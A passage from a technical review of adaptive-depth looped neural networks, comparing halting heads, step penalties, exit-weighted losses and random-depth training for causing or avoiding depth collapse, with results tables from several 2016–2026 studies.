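Optional relabelling may also make collapse less likely. From time to time, the program replaces a stored answer with a better one the model has found. During continued training on the random graphs, this made about 16% of the stored sets larger than the conventional solver's, by one node on average. The solved check therefore becomes harder to pass as the model improves, which should keep some runs long. Continued training cut the gap on new graphs from 2.53% to 1.11%, but it also added training time and better labels, so the gain can't be credited to longer runs.

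### Choosing where to iterate from token mismatches

During training, *Think-at-Hard*, the two-pass language model from Fu and colleagues, gives a token a second pass only if an initial prediction of that token was wrong. Training collapsed when that prediction came from the model being trained, because each first-pass error removed the loss that could have corrected it. This was a collapse of training rather than depth, since there is no evidence that the first pass took over the work of the second.

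Using a frozen reference model's predictions to select tokens for the second pass removes the feedback. The reference model's errors don't change during training, so the second pass keeps receiving the same tokens however good the first pass becomes. The resulting model did not suffer depth collapse, since its second pass could correct about half of the first pass's wrong predictions. Fixing the selection in advance kept the amount of training on the second pass from shrinking, but the second pass still learned mostly from failures.

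### The state of the direct evidence

Fu and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by training the same kind of network with several stopping rules. But their model had only two passes and did not compute a loss after each one. None of the experiments above compares oracle halting with another rule in a model that has a loss at every step, using the same data and number of updates. The claim that oracle halting causes depth collapse therefore rests on the mechanism and on indirect evidence.

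The indirect evidence supports the first half of the mechanism better than the second. In Dillon's log, runs get shorter as a model improves. Later steps can stay useful when this happens, as in the recursive puzzle models, at least with a random minimum and enough hard puzzles. Zhang and Swoboda could test the mechanism more directly by training their existing model on the graphs derived from logic problems, with and without the random minimum, and comparing the two forced-exit curves from the first step onward.

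## Collapse caused by step penalties and gate-weighted losses

A model's halting head can learn to stop at the first step even when no rule checks the model's answers. This can happen because training penalizes every step, or because the head's output weights each step's loss. In both cases the correct answer enters training only through the loss, so reaching a later step doesn't indicate that the previous answer was wrong.

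Training accuracy helps distinguish these causes from oracle halting. Under oracle halting, short runs coincide with high accuracy, whereas a step penalty can also shorten runs on examples the model gets wrong.

### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to choose how many steps to spend on each item. At each step a halting head outputs a probability $p_t$. The model adds these up and stops at step $N$, the first step at which the total reaches nearly 1. It then reads its answer from a weighted average of the states, in which the last state gets the leftover weight $R = 1 - \sum_{t<N} p_t$. Training minimises the loss on that answer plus a charge for the steps:

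$$\bar z = \sum_{t<N} p_t z_t + R\,z_N, \qquad L = \ell(\bar z, y) + \mu\,(N + R)$$

The weight $\mu$ sets how heavily each step is penalized. Graves reports large gains on four artificial tasks (parity, logic, addition and sorting) but not on predicting text, where the network used its extra steps at hard-to-predict places such as the gaps between words. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that a network that processed every item the same number of times did just as well on the tasks they studied. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from taking more steps rather than from choosing where to take them.

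The step penalty $N + R$ is hard to train with because $N$ is a whole number and changes in jumps. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots a case in which the second, third and fourth halting probabilities are all one third. As the first probability rises from 0 towards one third, the penalty falls gradually from 4.33 to 4. At one third, the model needs only three steps, and the penalty drops to 3.33. The gradient reflects the gradual decrease but not the drop, so it is a poor guide to how much a change in the head will shorten the run.

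A small change in $\mu$ can take a model from using every step to using one. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained looped language models at Apple with seven values of $\mu$ and a limit of eight steps. With $\mu$ at 0.003 or below, almost every token ran all eight steps. At 0.01 and 0.03, the number of steps varied between tokens. At 0.1 and above, every token stopped after one step at any stopping margin of 5% or more, as also happened with the penalty-trained heads in *RecurTrace*.

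The collapsed model still predicted text about as well as an ordinary network with the same layers, run once, so the penalty had in effect turned the looped model into an ordinary one. The collapsed model's error was 1.253 bits per byte, compared with 1.258 for the ordinary network and 1.203 for the model that ran nearly all its steps.

An extra step is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than the step penalty $\mu$. Early in training no step lowers the loss much, so even a modest penalty can favour stopping after one step. The later steps then don't get the training that could make them useful.

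### Starting with deep runs

Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, tested step penalties on Sudoku-Extreme. The model runs one block up to 18 times under Adaptive Computation Time and has memory tokens, which are extra learned vectors that serve as scratch space. With a step penalty of 0.001 from the first update, the model stopped after 3.7 steps on average and solved 3.8% of puzzles. When Sapunov phased the penalty in over 20,000 updates, the model used 11.4 steps and solved 57.0%. Without any penalty, it used about 17 steps and solved 56.9%.

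The model can still collapse without the penalty, because the head's starting point matters too. The head computes $p_t = \sigma(w \cdot z_t + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and $b$ is a bias that the designer sets before training. The usual bias of 0 gives probabilities near 0.5, so the total reaches 1 after two steps. Graves recommended a bias of +1 to prevent very long runs early in training, which makes the first runs even shorter. Sapunov proposes −3 instead. Each probability then starts at about 0.05, so the total is only about 0.85 after 18 steps and the model runs them all.

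With a bias of 0 and no step penalty, nine of Sapunov's 13 runs never solved more than 7.3% of puzzles. The other four solved between 40% and 57%. Sapunov then used the low bias to rerun the random seed on which every run had failed. Models with 8, 16 or 32 memory tokens rose from about 4% to between 54% and 58%. Models with 0, 4 or 64 memory tokens still failed, so starting deep is not enough by itself.

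It is also unclear why the low bias works. In four runs that combined it with a gradually increasing penalty, the mean stopping step fell from 18 to between 5 and 7 within about ten updates, then later climbed again. The bias therefore didn't simply hold the model at full depth until the later steps became useful. It may have helped the head recover from a shallow start, but Sapunov doesn't test this separately.

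The trapped models loosely fit both senses of depth collapse, because they stopped within a few steps and running one of them for up to 64 steps did not help. By contrast, the model trained with a gradual penalty solved 52% of puzzles near its training limit and 66% at twice that depth, so learning to stop earlier had not made its later steps useless. The trapped models' low accuracy rules out oracle halting as an explanation.

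### An exit distribution that weights the loss

*PonderNet* (2021) replaces the running total with a probability distribution over exits. Its stated motive, which Sapunov quotes, was that Adaptive Computation Time is unstable and sensitive to the price of a step. The halting head, often called a gate in this literature, outputs the chance $e_t$ of stopping at step $t$ if the model is still running. The probability of stopping exactly there is

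$$q_t = e_t \prod_{j<t}(1-e_j) \quad (t<T), \qquad q_T = \prod_{j<T}(1-e_j)$$

Here $q_t$ is a probability, whereas earlier it stood for a halting head's score. The gate-weighted objective, which *PonderNet* shares with several later looped models, is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\,\ell_t + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the average loss if the model picks its exit at random from $q$. The second term measures how far $q$ is from a chosen distribution $\pi$, the prior. *PonderNet* uses a geometric prior, in which the chance of stopping at each step is a constant $\lambda$. This prior pulls the head towards $1/\lambda$ steps on average and keeps some probability on all steps so that training continues to explore them.

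The same $q_t$ therefore determines where the model stops in use and multiplies the loss at each step in training. If $q_5$ is 0.02, the fifth answer contributes only 2% of its loss to the total, however bad that answer is.

Some models send gradients back through the whole loop, so a loss at one step also trains the steps before it. The total weight that reaches the computation at step $t$ is $\prod_{j<t}(1-e_j)$, the probability that the run reaches that step. This has the same form as the numerator of the update shares under oracle halting, with the head's exit probability $e_j$ in place of the chance of a correct answer. A head that assigns high exit probabilities to early steps can therefore leave later steps with little weight on examples the model has never solved.

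The head's preference for a step also reinforces itself. Apart from the prior, the objective falls whenever probability moves from a step with a higher loss to one with a lower loss. The favoured step then gets more training and improves further. If the head starts with most of its probability on the first step, the later steps may never reach as low a loss. If a later step is favoured early in training, the same process can drive the model to run for as many steps as it can.

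A prior doesn't always prevent this. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* reports that *PonderNet*-style training on binary addition often collapsed towards a nearly fixed stopping step, even with an added term that rewards spread-out distributions. Accuracy on problems outside the training range was lower and varied more between runs than with the paper's own method. That method draws one stopping step per example, computes the loss only at that step, and trains the head by reinforcement learning with the negative loss as the reward.

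### Fixed weights against learned weights

If the double role of $q_t$ causes the trouble, then separating the two jobs should help. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested this on arithmetic modulo 23, where every result wraps round to a number from 0 to 22. Each expression has up to ten operations, and the input doesn't state how many. The model loops four layers up to six times. Some versions trained a halting head and the network together on the gate-weighted objective. Others had no head at all and trained on a loss with fixed weights:

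$$L_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_{t=1}^{6} \pi_t\,\ell_t$$

The fixed weights were either equal or geometric. After training, Popescu and colleagues added a simple rule for when to stop, such as once the gap between the two highest-scoring answers passes a threshold. They chose the thresholds on one set of expressions and measured accuracy on another. The table gives the smallest average number of steps each version needed to reach a given accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

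| Loss weights | Stopping rule | 95% correct | 98% correct | 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | Score gap | 2.19 | 2.66 | Not reached |
| Learned, pulled towards equal | Linear head | 4.49 | 4.49 | Not reached |
| Learned, pulled towards equal | Two-layer head | 4.30 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Fixed, geometric ($\lambda=0.3$) | Score gap | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Learned, pulled towards geometric | Linear head | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
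| Learned, pulled towards geometric | Two-layer head | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |

The comparison favored the learned heads because Popescu and colleagues picked the best $\beta$ for each kind, but the fixed geometric weights still did clearly better. The models that reached 99% in about 1.5 steps had not undergone depth collapse. When every expression had to stop at the same step, they needed 3.5 steps on average to reach 99%, so the stopping rule was saving steps on easy expressions while harder ones ran longer.

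The learned heads also stopped later on harder expressions, as intended, but the network's answers at those exits were often wrong. In one jointly trained model, using the head to stop gave 75.4% accuracy after an average of 1.59 steps. Running all six steps raised accuracy only to 76.1%, while a fixed-weight model reached 100%. No stopping rule could have closed that gap, because most of the wrong answers were still wrong after the sixth step.

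One possible reason is that a learned head moves the loss on hard expressions to later steps, so the early steps are trained little on them. Fixed weights train every step on every expression. Popescu and colleagues found that their fixed-weight models gave useful early answers even on harder expressions, which fits this explanation.

They also checked whether the heads were too weak. They froze trained networks and fitted new heads to them, both linear and two-layer. On networks trained with fixed weights, the new heads stopped early and kept nearly all of the final accuracy. On networks that had been trained jointly with a head, the new heads did only about as well as the original one. The same type of head could therefore learn a good stopping rule on one network but not on the other, so the problem was what joint training had done to the network.

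The sweep of fixed weights isolates starvation even more cleanly, because these models had no halting head and the weights ignored whether an answer was correct. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the first step's share of the weight from 30% to 70% and cuts the last three steps' combined share from 34% to less than 3%. As $\lambda$ rose, the later states got worse, accuracy plateaued lower, and extra steps stopped helping. Heavy early weighting can therefore produce depth collapse without any leak of the answer.

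However, a moderate tilt towards early steps gave better results than equal weights, so giving later steps a falling share of the training is harmful only past a certain point. How far these results carry over to harder tasks is uncertain. In a second test, Popescu and colleagues asked models whether strings of up to 40 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Fixed and learned weights both gave about 99% accuracy. The main difference was that fixed weights used fewer steps, averaging 1.30 compared with 1.77 for the linear head when both used equal weights or an equal prior.

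### Heads that predict short runs and produce long ones

Wu and colleagues found the opposite failure in looped language models with 140 million to 1.3 billion weights. The models had a limit of eight steps and a geometric prior with a mean of about three. Their halting heads predicted that tokens needed 3.6 to 3.8 steps on average, but the models ran them for 7.6 to 7.9.

Part of the gap comes from the stopping rule, which commonly stops a token once the head's probabilities add up to 90%. This can happen much later than the average stopping step. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token has a 33% chance of stopping at step 1 and an 18% chance of stopping at step 8. Its average is 3.7 steps, but the total passes 90% only at step 8. The prior doesn't explain such long runs, since a head that matched it exactly would reach 90% at step 6.

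Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. With 370 million weights and about three steps, the error was 1.276 bits per byte. A model of the same size without a halting head, trained with random numbers of steps and then run for three, scored 1.108. Wu and colleagues trace this to the loss. Like Adaptive Computation Time, their first method averages the states and scores only the answer from that average, while the *PonderNet* loss scores the answer at every step:

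$$L_{\text{mixture}} = \ell\Big(\sum_t q_t z_t,\ y\Big), \qquad L_{\text{per-step}} = \sum_t q_t\,\ell(z_t,\ y)$$

Both also include the prior term. Under the mixture loss, no state has to produce an answer by itself. When Wu and colleagues ran all eight steps but read the answer from the last state alone, the error rose by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte. For comparison, their smallest and largest models differed by 0.24 bits per byte.

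Scoring every step removed this penalty, but with a weak prior the model still ran too long. At $\beta = 0.01$, the head's expected number of steps rose from about 3.0 to 5.55 during training. Tokens in the 370-million-weight model ran for more than six steps even when the rule stopped them as soon as the accumulated probability reached 5%. The forced-exit curves of the 140-million-weight models, measured in bits per byte (lower is better), show why.

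| Steps run | Weak prior ($\beta=0.01$) | Strong prior ($\beta=0.1$) | Very strong prior ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.714 | 1.317 | 1.261 |
| 3 | 1.502 | 1.225 | 1.228 |
| 5 | 1.400 | 1.216 | 1.226 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 1.215 | 1.226 |

With the weak prior, the head had moved the loss weights towards late steps, so the early steps received little training signal. Their answers were so poor that it made sense to run for many steps. The very strong prior had the reverse effect. Steps 4 to 8 together improved the score by only 0.002, and the head gave nearly every token the same shallow depth. This is close to depth collapse, and it comes from the same objective and network as the model that ran too long.

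The prior at $\beta = 0.1$ gave a useful tradeoff, worsening the score by 0.011 bits per byte at eight steps and improving it by 0.397 at one. With the mixture loss, the same prior made the one-step score slightly worse, so the improvement on this set of texts depended on both the prior and the choice of loss. On a second set, the pattern held at two to four steps but not at one, where a stronger prior improved the score with both losses.

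With the per-step loss and the strong prior, tokens stopped after about three steps, and the models scored about 0.02 bits per byte better than models without a halting head at equal depth. This lead was partly due to the models without a halting head having seldom trained at three steps or fewer. When Wu and colleagues retrained those models on runs with fewer steps, the lead shrank to about a third of its size. The halting head had still learned something about which tokens need more steps, because shuffling its chosen depths among the tokens made predictions worse by 0.008 bits per byte.

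Even these shorter runs saved less computation than the average suggests. When a server generates 32 texts at once, every pass through the model runs for as many steps as its slowest token needs. Passes then took 4.4 to 4.7 steps, which eliminated most of the lead.

### Ouro's two training stages

The designers of Ouro expected the drift towards long runs. Zhu and colleagues explain that later loops usually have a lower loss, so the gradient moves exit probability towards them. Those loops then receive more training and improve further, until nearly all the probability sits on the last one. To counter this, the first stage of training subtracts $\beta H(q)$ from the weighted loss, where the entropy $H(q)$ is larger when the exits are more evenly spread. This amounts to using a uniform prior, since

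$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = -H(q) + \log T$$

and $\log T$ is a constant. Zhu and colleagues chose a uniform prior over a geometric one so that the difficulty of the input, rather than a general preference for short runs, would determine the exit. They began with eight loops and $\beta = 0.1$. After the loss became unstable they cut the loops to four, and they lowered $\beta$ to 0.05 to reduce the conflict between predicting text and spreading out the exits.

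A uniform prior discourages collapse in either direction, but it gives the head little reason to save computation. The second stage therefore freezes the language model and trains only the head. For each token it measures how much the latest loop lowered the loss, and turns this into a target probability of continuing:

$$I_t = \max(0,\ \ell_{t-1} - \ell_t), \qquad w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big)$$

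An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, and an improvement of 0.005 gives 0.5. Because the language model no longer changes, the head's decisions can't deprive any loop of training.

These targets never strongly favor stopping. Since $I_t$ is never negative, $w_t$ never falls below 0.44, even for a loop that brought no improvement. A head that matched the targets exactly would never give more than a 56% chance of stopping at a step, so its cumulative stopping probability would be slow to reach a high threshold. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that Ouro's larger model ran an average of 3.998 of its four loops under a 90% threshold. At a threshold of 50%, it ran 3.55 on average and predicted text almost as well as at full depth.

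Popescu and colleagues compared the finished heads with simple rules based on confidence or on how much the state was still changing. They tested both sizes of Ouro on six benchmarks, choosing the thresholds on separate questions. The best simple rule was more accurate than the head in five of the 12 cases and used fewer loops in seven, including three where it did both. Many of the accuracy differences were small and came from single runs, so this is better evidence that a trained head is unnecessary than that it is harmful. Ouro's later loops were still useful. On the smaller model, running all four loops gave 84.0% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 82.4% when the head stopped after an average of 2.53 loops.

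## Choosing training depth without consulting the answer

A training program avoids the leak entirely if it decides how long to work on an example without checking the answer. It can fix the number of steps $D$ for all examples or draw it at random. Solved and unsolved examples then continue alike, so reaching step $t$ carries no information about the answer:

$$P(y \mid x,\ D \ge t) = P(y \mid x)$$

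Later steps start from solved grids as well as wrong ones, so the model is also trained to leave a correct answer unchanged. The drawback is that the program runs extra steps on puzzles the model has already solved.

### The price of later steps

With a fixed depth of 16 and a loss after every step, each step gets the same share of the training. Ren and Liu point out that cutting gradients between steps keeps compute proportional to the number of steps, whereas backpropagating every loss through the whole run would make it grow with the square of that number. Even so, if the model solves 90% of the puzzles still running at each step, fixed depth takes 14 times as much compute per puzzle as oracle halting. The gap in *Think Before You Paint* is smaller, at 72 hours against 26.

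Drawing the depth uniformly from 1 to 16 roughly halves this computation. A compromise that takes less computation keeps the correctness check but requires a minimum number of steps before the check can end a run. The table compares these rules at $c = 0.9$ with a limit of 16 steps, assuming that a solved puzzle stays solved.

| Rule | Mean steps | Losses at step 1 | Losses at steps 2–4 | Losses after step 4 | Puzzles per 16,000 losses |
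|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle halting | 1.11 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 14,400 |
| Minimum of two steps | 2.01 | 50% | 50% | 0.006% | 7,960 |
| Minimum of four steps | 4.00 | 25% | 75% | 0.003% | 4,000 |
| Random minimum (2–16) on 10% of runs | 1.90 | 53% | 20% | 27% | 8,420 |
| Uniform random depth, 1–16 | 8.5 | 12% | 31% | 57% | 1,880 |
| Fixed depth of 16 | 16 | 6% | 19% | 75% | 1,000 |

A two-step minimum raises the second step's share of the losses from 9% to about 50%, and a four-step minimum gives each of the first four steps a quarter. Neither helps at steps beyond its minimum. The random minimum that Glass and colleagues use takes slightly less compute than a two-step minimum, yet it puts 27% of the losses after step 4, because a few long runs are enough to cover every depth.

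These shares overstate the repair. Under oracle halting, 1,000 puzzles produce 111 losses after the first step, all from steps that start with a wrong grid. A two-step minimum produces the same 111, plus 900 from steps that start with a solved grid, where the loss is already close to zero. The model therefore gets plenty of practice at keeping correct answers, but no additional practice at correcting wrong ones. More practice at correction would require harder puzzles or a first step that solves fewer of them.

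Setting a minimum number of steps also only delays the leak. In the earlier example with 800 A answers and 200 B answers, a two-step minimum sends all 1,000 examples to step 2, where the model learns to answer A. Only the B examples reach step 3, where it learns to answer B. Training for $k$ extra steps after the first correct answer likewise only delays the leak by $k$ steps. Wang and colleagues also found, on long box-tracking lists, that extra steps do not always teach a model to hold its answer.

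### Random depth in language models

Random depth is common in looped language models. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, used it to train Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights. They draw the number of steps $r$ in two stages:

$$s \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\log \bar r - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2,\ \sigma\right), \qquad r \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(e^{s}) + 1$$

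The first draw sets a typical run length, and the second picks a whole number around it. With $\bar r = 32$ and $\sigma = 1/2$, most runs are shorter than the mean and a few are much longer. *RecurTrace* uses the same scheme with a mean of four and a limit of eight. About 10% of its runs have one loop, 56% have two to four, and 20% have six or more.

Geiping and colleagues compute the loss only after the last step and trace the gradient back through at most eight steps, so runs longer than that need no extra memory for gradients. All processors use the same depth at the same time, because otherwise they would have to wait for the one with the longest run. Training their model, Huginn, still took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights.

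The exact distribution seems to matter little. Geiping and colleagues compared seven distributions on a small model. Uniform draws did worst, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.33, compared with 12.97 for the log-normal Poisson scheme.

Huginn's later steps became more useful as training went on. Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, its accuracy on a set of easy science questions rose from 53.6% to 69.9% with 32 steps, but only from 34.0% to 34.9% with one step.

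Training at random depth does not always prevent depth collapse. In an earlier training run by Geiping and colleagues, which had no halting rule, the model learned to ignore the state passed from one step to the next, and its perplexity was the same with 1 step as with 32. They fixed this by rearranging the normalisation layers, which control the size of the state, and lowering the learning rate. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) nevertheless relies on random depth alone, without a halting head or step penalty, to avoid the failures associated with them.

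Much of the extra computation used to train at random depths may be unnecessary. In *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained models at a fixed two loops for the first 67% of training, then drew the depth uniformly from 1 to 16. By their estimate, this took 45% less computation than using random depth throughout, and the loss averaged over all 16 depths stayed within 0.5% of the loss from that method. For models with a billion weights that started at four loops, the reduction was 31% to 37%.

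Training needs to finish at random depths because models trained at a fixed depth specialise in it. In a test of memorised facts about fictional people, models trained at one depth recalled the facts best near that depth and poorly far from it. Random depths can correct this quickly, though. When random-depth training began, an update with 16 loops improved the model more at large depths than one with 4 loops. After 16 updates at random depths, Piterbarg and colleagues could no longer detect an advantage averaged over depths.

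### Keeping the loss off the first step

With the minimum in the table above, training still applies a loss to the first step of every run. A minimum of two steps has a stronger effect if the loss applies only to the last step, because the model is then never trained to produce a finished answer after one step. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* tested this on small language models in which a learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the contribution of each extra pass.

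When the number of training passes was drawn from one to six, every gate settled between about 0.1 and 0.5, so extra passes made only small corrections to the first pass's result. When it was drawn from two to four, the average gate was 0.6 to 0.9 in the last four of the model's six blocks. The table gives the trained models' prediction loss (lower is better) when run for different numbers of passes.

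| Passes in training | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4.956 | 2.919 | 3.011 | 3.140 | 3.749 |
| 1 to 6 | 3.001 | 2.932 | 2.918 | 2.916 | 2.921 |
| 2 to 4 | 4.602 | 2.927 | 2.909 | 2.911 | 2.926 |

The paper concludes that the minimum number of passes determines whether extra passes contribute substantially. That is plausible, but the maximum also changed, from six to four. The practical benefit was slight, since the best losses differ by only 0.007, and the model with the higher minimum is useless after one pass.

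Whether to include one-step runs therefore depends on how people will use the model. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a language model with a 40-layer loop, draws one to four loops with equal probability and then makes a rotating tenth of its processors run only one, so about a third of its training runs have a single loop. By contrast, with Geiping and colleagues' settings for Huginn, fewer than one run in 10,000 would have a single step.

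### A loop count tied to input length

Another rule that ignores the answer sets the number of steps by the size of the problem. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) points out that this requires knowing each problem's complexity, and uses fixed or random counts instead. Even when the complexity is known, matching it exactly makes problem length and step count perfectly correlated in training. For example, every 12-digit sum gets its loss after exactly 12 steps. A model can then come to depend on the exact count instead of learning a procedure that reaches an answer and keeps it.

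*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* attributes the unreliability of looped models on long inputs to this spurious cue. The researchers trained models on four tasks: adding binary numbers, a bracket-matching language called Dyck-1, listing the distinct symbols in a sequence (Unique Set), and copying a sequence. Training inputs had fewer than 20 symbols or digits, and test inputs had 20 to 60. An answer counted only if the whole output was correct.

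The table compares four ways of choosing training depth: a fixed 20 steps, a count equal to the input length $n$, a random count within five of $n$, and RL-Halting, which learns the distribution of depths. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy in per cent under a stopping rule that doesn't need the answer. The second is any-step accuracy, followed by its standard deviation across training runs (32 for addition and 18 for each other task).

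| Task | 20 steps | $n$ steps | $n \pm 5$ steps | RL-Halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17.8 / 34.2 ± 7.4 | 14.3 / 22.1 ± 9.9 | 29.6 / 30.9 ± 5.9 | 39.2 / 45.0 ± 2.7 |
| Dyck-1 | 51.8 / 84.6 ± 23.8 | 34.2 / 66.6 ± 33.3 | 85.4 / 88.2 ± 18.7 | 93.2 / 97.5 ± 3.6 |
| Unique Set | 24.4 / 66.1 ± 34.0 | 64.5 / 78.5 ± 17.5 | 68.8 / 73.2 ± 9.3 | 77.5 / 82.8 ± 3.3 |
| Copy | 33.0 / 62.3 ± 27.7 | 43.8 / 68.7 ± 13.2 | 54.4 / 55.9 ± 8.5 | 41.3 / 43.2 ± 2.7 |

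Randomising the count around $n$ made training runs more alike on every task and raised usable accuracy. It also cut the gap between any-step and usable accuracy from as much as 32.4 percentage points to between 1.3 and 4.4. Part of this reduction came from lower any-step accuracy on Unique Set and Copy, where the models found the right answer less often but were more likely to have it when they stopped.

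Models trained with a fixed 20 steps had no length cue and still showed the largest gaps, so the cue can't be the whole explanation. On addition, drawing the number of steps from 15 to 25 instead of fixing it at 20 cut the standard deviation from 7.4 to 4.7 without changing the mean. Averaging the loss over all the depths within five of $n$, instead of drawing one, lowered the standard deviation further, to 3.9, but any-step accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 30.9% for random draws. The stability therefore seems to come from training at several neighbouring depths, whether or not they are drawn at random.

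### Learning the depth distribution from the loss

RL-Halting replaces the hand-made distribution with a learned one. As in *PonderNet*, a halting head's stopping probabilities give a distribution $\pi(\tau \mid x)$ over depths. The program draws one depth $\tau$, computes the loss only there, and uses the negative loss as a reward $R$. It then moves the head's weights $\phi$ in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi(\tau \mid x) + \lambda\,\nabla_\phi H(\pi), \qquad R = -\ell_\tau$$

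where $b$ is a running average of past rewards and $H$ is the entropy. If the drawn depth gives a lower loss than usual, the head makes that depth more likely.

RL-Halting's reward uses the correct answer because the loss does. The answer affects only later weight updates, while the draw depends on the input, the weights and chance. RL-Halting therefore uses the answer much as a labelled halting head does. The answer doesn't leak directly into the draw, though the head could still memorise training examples.

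Sampling occasionally gives a rarer depth the full loss, which trains the network at that depth and gives the head a measure of how well it works. Sampling isn't enough by itself, because each depth's weight in the network's training, averaged over many draws, equals its probability, as in *PonderNet*. The same self-reinforcing feedback can therefore still develop. The entropy bonus counteracts it by rewarding the head for spreading its choices across depths.

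Without the bonus, the head settled on nearly the same small depth every time, and any-step accuracy on addition fell to 12.5%. A bonus weight of $\lambda = 0.001$ gave 45.0%, and 0.1 gave 31.4%. The bonus doesn't fully explain RL-Halting's advantage, because a *PonderNet*-style model with an entropy weight of 0.01 reached only 29.4%, with a standard deviation of 15.1. RL-Halting also prevents the head's updates from changing the looped block, which may help, but the study doesn't test this separately.

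RL-Halting stopped stably but did not always learn a better procedure. On Copy, it had the lowest any-step accuracy of the four methods. It also saves no training computation, because the program runs all 20 steps to calculate the distribution. Random counts around $n$ take practically as many steps here, 19.99 on average, because each batch runs as long as its deepest example. A higher training limit did not always improve accuracy. On addition, RL-Halting's any-step accuracy was 26.3% with a limit of 5 steps, 48.7% with 10 and 45.0% with 20.

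The gap between its two accuracies is only approximate, because the search for any-step accuracy covers depths up to $n + 2$, while the head can stop at any depth up to 30. On inputs of length 20 or 25, the head can therefore stop at a depth that the search doesn't cover.

### The Recursive Stem Model

*Form Follows Function* (Hakimi, 2026) trains a puzzle solver similar to the Tiny Recursive Model but computes a loss only at the last step. The earlier steps are a warm-up that updates the state, and the program cuts the gradient before the last step. On Sudoku, about 1% of updates let the gradient flow back one step further. Every training run has at least two steps, so apart from those updates, the first step is never trained directly.

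The number of steps and the computation in each step both grow at set points during training. The number of steps reaches about 20, and only 5% of training uses the maximum depth. Short early runs save computation, and the warm-up steps need no backward pass. If the warm-up has already solved a puzzle, the loss trains the last step to keep the solution. Hakimi reports that accuracy doesn't drop when the finished model runs much longer than it did in training.

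The model solves 97.5% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles after about an hour of training on one processor, and can run for up to about 20,000 steps at test time. Hakimi compares this with about 87% after 12 hours of training for the Tiny Recursive Model and reports a speedup of more than 20 times, although these training times differ by a factor of only about 12. The longer test runs may explain much of the difference in accuracy. Glass and colleagues' simplified version, trained with a loss at every step, reached 96.7% when it ran for 64 steps.

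Hakimi argues that a loss at every step encourages greedy answers, because it rewards a grid that looks right early over a state that leads to the solution later. But because training cuts the gradient, the Recursive Stem Model's warm-up steps get no credit for leaving a useful half-finished state either. Its last step must still produce the whole solution from whatever state it receives. The clearer difference is that deep supervision also requires a full solution from the blank starting state.

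Some evidence supports the claim. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues described earlier, adding a loss at every step lowered Sudoku accuracy when the weights changed only once per run, but per-step training did far better overall when the weights changed after every loss. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) also suggests that deep supervision is a main driver of performance on Sudoku-Extreme and the ARC-AGI-1 pattern puzzles.

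Training on the final answer alone can also fail badly. In *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026), a language model that solves puzzles by repeated updates reached 7.2% on Sudoku-Extreme when trained this way and 64.4% when trained on selected intermediate states. Deep supervision instead uses the full solution as the target at every step, so the result supports guiding the model at intermediate steps, but not deep supervision in particular.

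Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2026) compared loss placements more directly in *Best-of-Depth* by fine-tuning Huginn to write programs. On a set of 500 programming problems, applying the loss only at the last step gave 1.8% accuracy after 4 steps and 31.4% after 32. Averaging the per-step losses gave 10.4% after 4 steps and 29.0% after 32. Averaging therefore improved early answers, as expected from Hakimi's argument, but slightly reduced accuracy at later steps. On a second set of 164 problems, averaging helped after 4 steps and made almost no difference after 32.

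Takashiro and colleagues also tried applying the loss only at the step whose answer was closest to the correct one. This method uses the correct answer to choose where to apply the loss but not when to stop, so the model can't infer from a run continuing that its earlier answers were wrong. They tested it on a chess puzzle in which five queens are already on the board and five more must be added so that no queen attacks another. On 1,000 test puzzles that each had several solutions, a single run found an average of 91% of the solutions across its steps, compared with 46% for last-step training. Moving from one candidate to another is useful here because a program can check each board without an answer key.

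The Recursive Stem Model simultaneously changes where the loss is applied, how far the gradient reaches and how depth grows. Hakimi presents the work as a concept paper, with a total budget of $50 and no systematic ablations, so the model's high accuracy can't be credited to dropping the per-step losses.

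## Stopping signals that work without the answer

Training at varied depths can keep a model's later steps useful, but it doesn't determine when the model should stop. At inference, a stopping rule can use only the input, the state and the model's own answers. Some rules compute a number from these and compare it with a threshold. Others use a halting head, often trained on labels derived from the correct answer.

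### Confidence

After step $t$, the readout gives each candidate answer $k$ a probability $p_t(k)$. Three common measures of confidence are the top probability, the margin between the two best candidates, and the entropy:

$$c_t = \max_k p_t(k), \qquad m_t = p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}, \qquad H_t = -\sum_k p_t(k)\log p_t(k)$$

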